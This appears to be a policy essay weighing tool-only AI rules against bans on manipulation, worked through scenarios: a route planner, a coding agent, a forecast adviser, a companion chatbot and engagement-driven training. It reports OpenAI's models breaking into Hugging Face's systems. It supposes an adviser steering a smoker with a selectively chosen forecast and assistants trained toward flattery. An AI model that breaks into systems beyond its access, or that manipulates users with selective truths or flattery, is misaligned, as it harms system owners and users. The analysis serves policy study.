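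Even the route planner can do harm that neither approach addresses. Gwern points out that advice suited to each driver separately can slow everyone down, an example of Braess's paradox. Suppose 4,000 people drive to work by two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow one that takes a minute for every 100 cars on it. The drivers split evenly, so everyone's trip takes 45 + 20 = 65 minutes. Then the planner shows them a very short lane that lets them use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. A narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes, so the planner correctly sends everyone that way. The trip now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, but a driver who went back to an old route would need 85.

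The planner gave every driver accurate information and had no goal concerning them. A city could fix the problem by closing the lane, but neither a definition of agency nor a ban on manipulation would help officials notice the problem.

Tool-only policy has a clear advantage for the coding agent. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the harm didn't come from flattering or deceiving a user, so laws about influence on users had little bearing on it. Limits on autonomy, or liability for what autonomous systems do, address this sort of harm directly. But a highly capable agent that only writes and runs code might count as narrow under Aguirre's definition, and it could still break into a system. Restricting such an agent would then depend on his requirement that control keep pace with capability.

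The Scientist AI adviser could discourage the smoker with a forecast of 20% when 80% would have been equally accurate. Aguirre's definition allows this because the adviser only answers questions. Article 5 probably allows it too, because a true forecast is not a deceptive technique. If a company used the adviser's forecasts to choose the message most likely to bring an adult back, an investigator would have to prove manipulation and significant harm for Article 5 to apply.

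The companion shows why governments may want both approaches, and some supporters of tool AI already want both. In its *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act*, published on 7 December 2026, the Future of Life Institute welcomed the proposal and asked for its protections to be independently verified. The institute's founders included Aguirre, Tegmark and Tallinn, who had discussed the original pseudocode with Karnofsky.

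Both approaches together would still do little for the woman with the job. Her assistant is passive enough to count as a tool, and she is an adult, so the New York and KIDS Act limits on memory and simulated relationships stop applying to her once she proves her age. The Digital Fairness Act might help, since it would protect consumers of all ages from manipulative and addictive design. But it is only a proposal, and neither the Parliament nor the member states have taken a position on it (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

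Legislators have also paid little attention to how companies train and select their models. Roeingh notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly address training, although training can produce the agreeable, human-like replies that make a chatbot feel like a friend. New York's restriction on engagement optimisation comes closer, but it applies only to minors and only when engagement overrides a safety rule. A law could forbid companies to reward or release a model because its users came back more often. An investigator could then examine the training rewards and release test results without reading private conversations or guessing what a user would otherwise have done. A company could still choose a version for another reason that happened to favour flattery, so the finished assistant's effects on people would still need testing.
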